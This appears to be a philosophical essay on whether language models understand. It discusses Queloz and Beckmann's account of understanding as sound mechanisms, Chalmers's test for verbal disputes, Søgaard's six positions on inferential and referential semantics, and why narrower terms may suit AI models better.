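They call a set of mechanisms sound for a task if its states match the things that matter in the subject and how those things depend on one another. The match must not be an accident, and the mechanisms must use it to reach their answers, so that they would usually be right if they were in control. According to Queloz and Beckmann, a model understands what it is doing in a given case if:

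1. it contains a sound set of mechanisms for the task,
2. the case activates them,
3. the model applies them correctly to the case, and
4. they control the answer.

A model understands a whole subject, for a given task, to the extent that it meets these conditions across a stated range of cases. It may use different mechanisms in different cases.

This allows Queloz and Beckmann to separate the depth of a model's understanding from its hold. Depth is how accurate and general the mechanisms are, and hold is how reliably the model applies them and how consistently they determine its output. The taxi network had an accurate map but sometimes lost track of its position, so its understanding of Manhattan had more depth than hold. A program that always follows one crude rule has little depth but a firm hold. Both systems make scattered mistakes, so test scores may not distinguish them, but improving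 the program requires a better rule, whereas improving the taxi network requires better use of the map it already has.

Base models may lag behind reasoning models partly because they don't reliably use skills they already have. In a 2026 experiment by Venhoff and colleagues, a simple classifier chose when a base model should plan, check its work or go back, and the researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to prompt each move. This closed most of the gap between the base model and a fully trained reasoning model. The base model could apparently already make these moves but could not reliably choose when to make them.

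Queloz and Beckmann also warn against treating every heuristic as a sign that understanding is missing. If a pupil adds whenever a problem contains the word "more" and subtracts whenever it contains "less", his teacher has good reason to doubt that he understands the problems. But heuristics can be parts of a sound procedure, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Queloz and Beckmann therefore reject Freeborn's word "fractured", which suggests that something whole has broken. They think many mechanisms can make a model more accurate and robust. Freeborn's word still suits cases where the pieces don't combine, such as the network that could repeat only even numbers.

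### Understanding or only reliability?

The definition requires more than reliability, although mechanisms are sound partly because they would usually give the right answer. A list of stored sums can be perfectly reliable on the questions it covers without using the relations between numbers, so the definition distinguishes it from a program that adds.

A pocket calculator is a harder case because, by the definition, it seems to understand addition deeply and with a firm hold, but few people would say that it understands anything. Its states match numbers, its steps match addition, and no competing process determines the answer. Queloz and Beckmann could reply that they wrote the definition for AI models, or that the calculator understands only one task and can't explain a sum or find someone else's mistake. But they treat doing a sum and explaining it as separate capacities, so being unable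 to explain doesn't count against understanding how to add. Their definition requires more than reliability but less than most people mean by understanding, partly because they set out to redesign the concept to help people decide when to trust a model's output.

### Banning the word

If Queloz and Beckmann can redesign the concept of understanding, so can everyone else, and people who seem to disagree about models may just be using different definitions. The psychologist and philosopher William James described a dispute of this kind. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel moves around the trunk, always keeping the tree between them, and people disagree about whether the man goes around the squirrel. The dispute ends once they distinguish two meanings of "go around". The man goes around the squirrel if this means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing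 in front of it, beside it and behind it.

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly from a disagreement about what a word means. He tests for this by banning the word and asking whether the two sides can still state a disagreement that was part of the original one. If they can, and the new disagreement isn't verbal too, the original dispute was at least partly about something else. If they can't, it was probably verbal. If the two sides define the word differently, they can replace it with a new word for each definition and see whether they still disagree.

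Chalmers allows an exception for concepts so basic that a disagreement about them can't be put in other words. For example, two people might agree about everything in a mouse's brain and behavior but disagree about whether the mouse has experiences. Chalmers regards this as a real disagreement and calls such disputes "bedrock".

Imagine three people arguing about whether a text-only model understands the word "coconut". Rosa says it doesn't, because understanding a word requires a connection with the things it refers to. Carl says it does, because the model has learned how coconuts are related to palm trees, shells and milk. Elena says it doesn't, because nothing can understand without having experiences.

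With the word "understand" banned, Rosa and Carl may discover that they agree. Both may think that the model uses the right relations between concepts and that only text connects it with coconuts. In that case, their dispute was like the one about the squirrel. Carl and Elena may likewise agree that the model has useful concepts and no experiences. But other disagreements could remain:

| Question that remains | How to settle it |
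|---|---|
| Does the model use relations between concepts, or only repeat familiar sentences? | New problems and interventions |
| Will a model that has never perceived a coconut fail at some task, such as judging a new coconut catapult? | Tests of the task |
| Does the model's word "coconut" refer to coconuts? | A theory of reference, unless this dispute is verbal too |
| Does the model have experiences? | No agreed method |
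| Is there anything a system without experiences cannot do? | Tests, if someone can name the ability |

Whether the dispute is only about the word therefore depends on who is arguing. Bender and Koller's claim about arithmetic, for instance, was a prediction that GPT-3 proved wrong.

### Søgaard's six positions

Published views differ in similar ways. Søgaard sorts them by whether they credit models with inferential semantics, which concerns how expressions relate to one another, and referential semantics, which concerns how expressions relate to things. He finds five standard positions and defends a sixth:

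| Relations between expressions | Reference to things | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Searle; Bender and Koller |
| Yes | No | Piantadosi and Hill |
| Yes | Yes, through an internal world model | Søgaard's earlier work |
| Yes | Yes, through causal chains | Koch |
| Yes | Only in chatbots trained with human feedback | Mollo and Millière |
| Yes | Yes, through both world models and causal chains | Søgaard's current view |

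Søgaard suspects that Searle's side and Piantadosi and Hill's side largely agree. Both can accept that a model infers "She bought a vehicle" from "She bought a car", but Searle's side calls this ability syntax. Little of this dispute may remain if we stop using the words "syntax" and "semantics". Someone who denied that models grasp such relations at all would have to claim that the models had memorized every inference. Søgaard replies that models are too small to store all their training text and that they handle sentences that were not in that text.

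Søgaard also argues against the view that only chatbots can refer. Suppose developers train a model on human feedback, but it is already so good that none of its weights change. On this view, the resulting chatbot's words refer to things but the identical original model's words don't, which Søgaard finds absurd. A defender could reply that history can matter, since a perfect forgery differs from a real banknote only in its history. But the two models would give the same answers and make the same mistakes, so people who agree about their weights, behavior and histories seem to disagree only about the word "refer".

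In another of Søgaard's examples, two models differ in a way that doesn't depend on how we use the word "understanding". They learn from the same text but start with different random weights. Both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because it has connected slamming with doors and the other because it has connected the name Benny with doors. Their words have the same causal history, but the models will probably give different answers about what Anna slammed. So even if causal history is enough for reference, it isn't enough for understanding in Carl's sense. Søgaard's map leaves out experience, so it doesn't include Elena's view.

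### "It is only a word"

Queloz and Beckmann argue that people who have to decide when to trust a model can't avoid asking whether it understands. They imagine a doctor who asks a model about a puzzling case. Even if she thinks of the model as a pattern-matcher, she needs to distinguish the pattern-matching that produces good diagnoses from the kind that produces absurd ones. She can't tell from a score of 95% on a medical test whether the model is right this time. She could check its record on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on the patient's disease, which is what she wants to find out.

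She therefore has to ask how the model reached its answer. Would it have given a different diagnosis if the causes had been different? Does the diagnosis fit what it says about treatment? Philosophers use questions like these to explain what understanding is, so Queloz and Beckmann argue that she has brought the concept back under another name.

Queloz and Beckmann's argument shows that the doctor needs a distinction, but not that she needs the word "understanding" for it. She distinguishes accurate thermometers from faulty ones without supposing that a thermometer understands fever. They could answer that a thermometer does one job under known conditions, whereas she consults the model about cases nobody has tested. Even so, she can judge how the model reached its diagnosis without deciding whether it has experiences.

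Another response is to replace the word "understanding" with narrower terms. Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, argue that critics of language models wrongly treat understanding as one thing. If someone carrying a heavy load calls out "Door!", a listener may be able to use the word in a sentence, point to the door, or realize that the person wants it opened. A listener may have some of these abilities without the others. Defays (2026), in *Forms of Understanding in Artificial Intelligence*, reports that Chalmers proposed three terms in a 2023 talk. Someone has explanatory understanding of a thing if she can explain it, use-based understanding if she can use it appropriately, for example in reasoning, and phenomenal understanding if she has the experience of understanding it. With these terms, Carl could say that the model has use-based understanding of coconuts, and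 Elena could agree but deny that it has phenomenal understanding.

Narrower terms lose a useful feature of the word "understand", which covers several abilities at once. When we say that a doctor understands a disease, we credit her with all of these abilities, which is usually safe because they tend to go together in people. A model is more likely to have some without the others, so narrower terms suit models better, at least until their abilities go together as reliably as ours.

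A dispute about a word can also have serious consequences. As Chalmers points out, what people count as "torture" affects how they respond to an act, even if philosophers can distinguish several senses of the word. Chen and colleagues give the example of an AI psychiatrist that can prescribe drugs for anxiety. People might agree about its test results and internal workings but disagree about whether it understands anxiety, and therefore about whether to allow it. If a law required such a system to "understand" its patients, a court would have to decide what that meant. Regulators could test whether the system complied if the law instead required it to recognize when a drug was unsuitable and explain why.
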